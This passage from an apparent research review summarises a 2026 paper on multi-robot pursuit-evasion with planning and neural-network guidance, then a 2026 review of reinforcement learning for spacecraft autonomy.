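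In *AMBUSH*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested their robots against people who could adapt. Their pursuers chase an evader that can be twice as fast, among many obstacles. Some pursuers drive it towards others hiding behind corners. A planning program chooses the roles and positions, and a neural network helps it judge which plans are promising. The network raised the capture rate by 25% and cut the capture time by 17%. In the hardware tests, the pursuers also caught evaders controlled by people, some of whom could see the whole area. The method relies more on planning than on learned reactions, and it assumes that the pursuers always know where the evader is.

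Researchers have also studied reinforcement learning for orbital games, where hardware tests are much harder to arrange. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 203 papers on spacecraft and related systems and found that most of the evidence still came from simulations.
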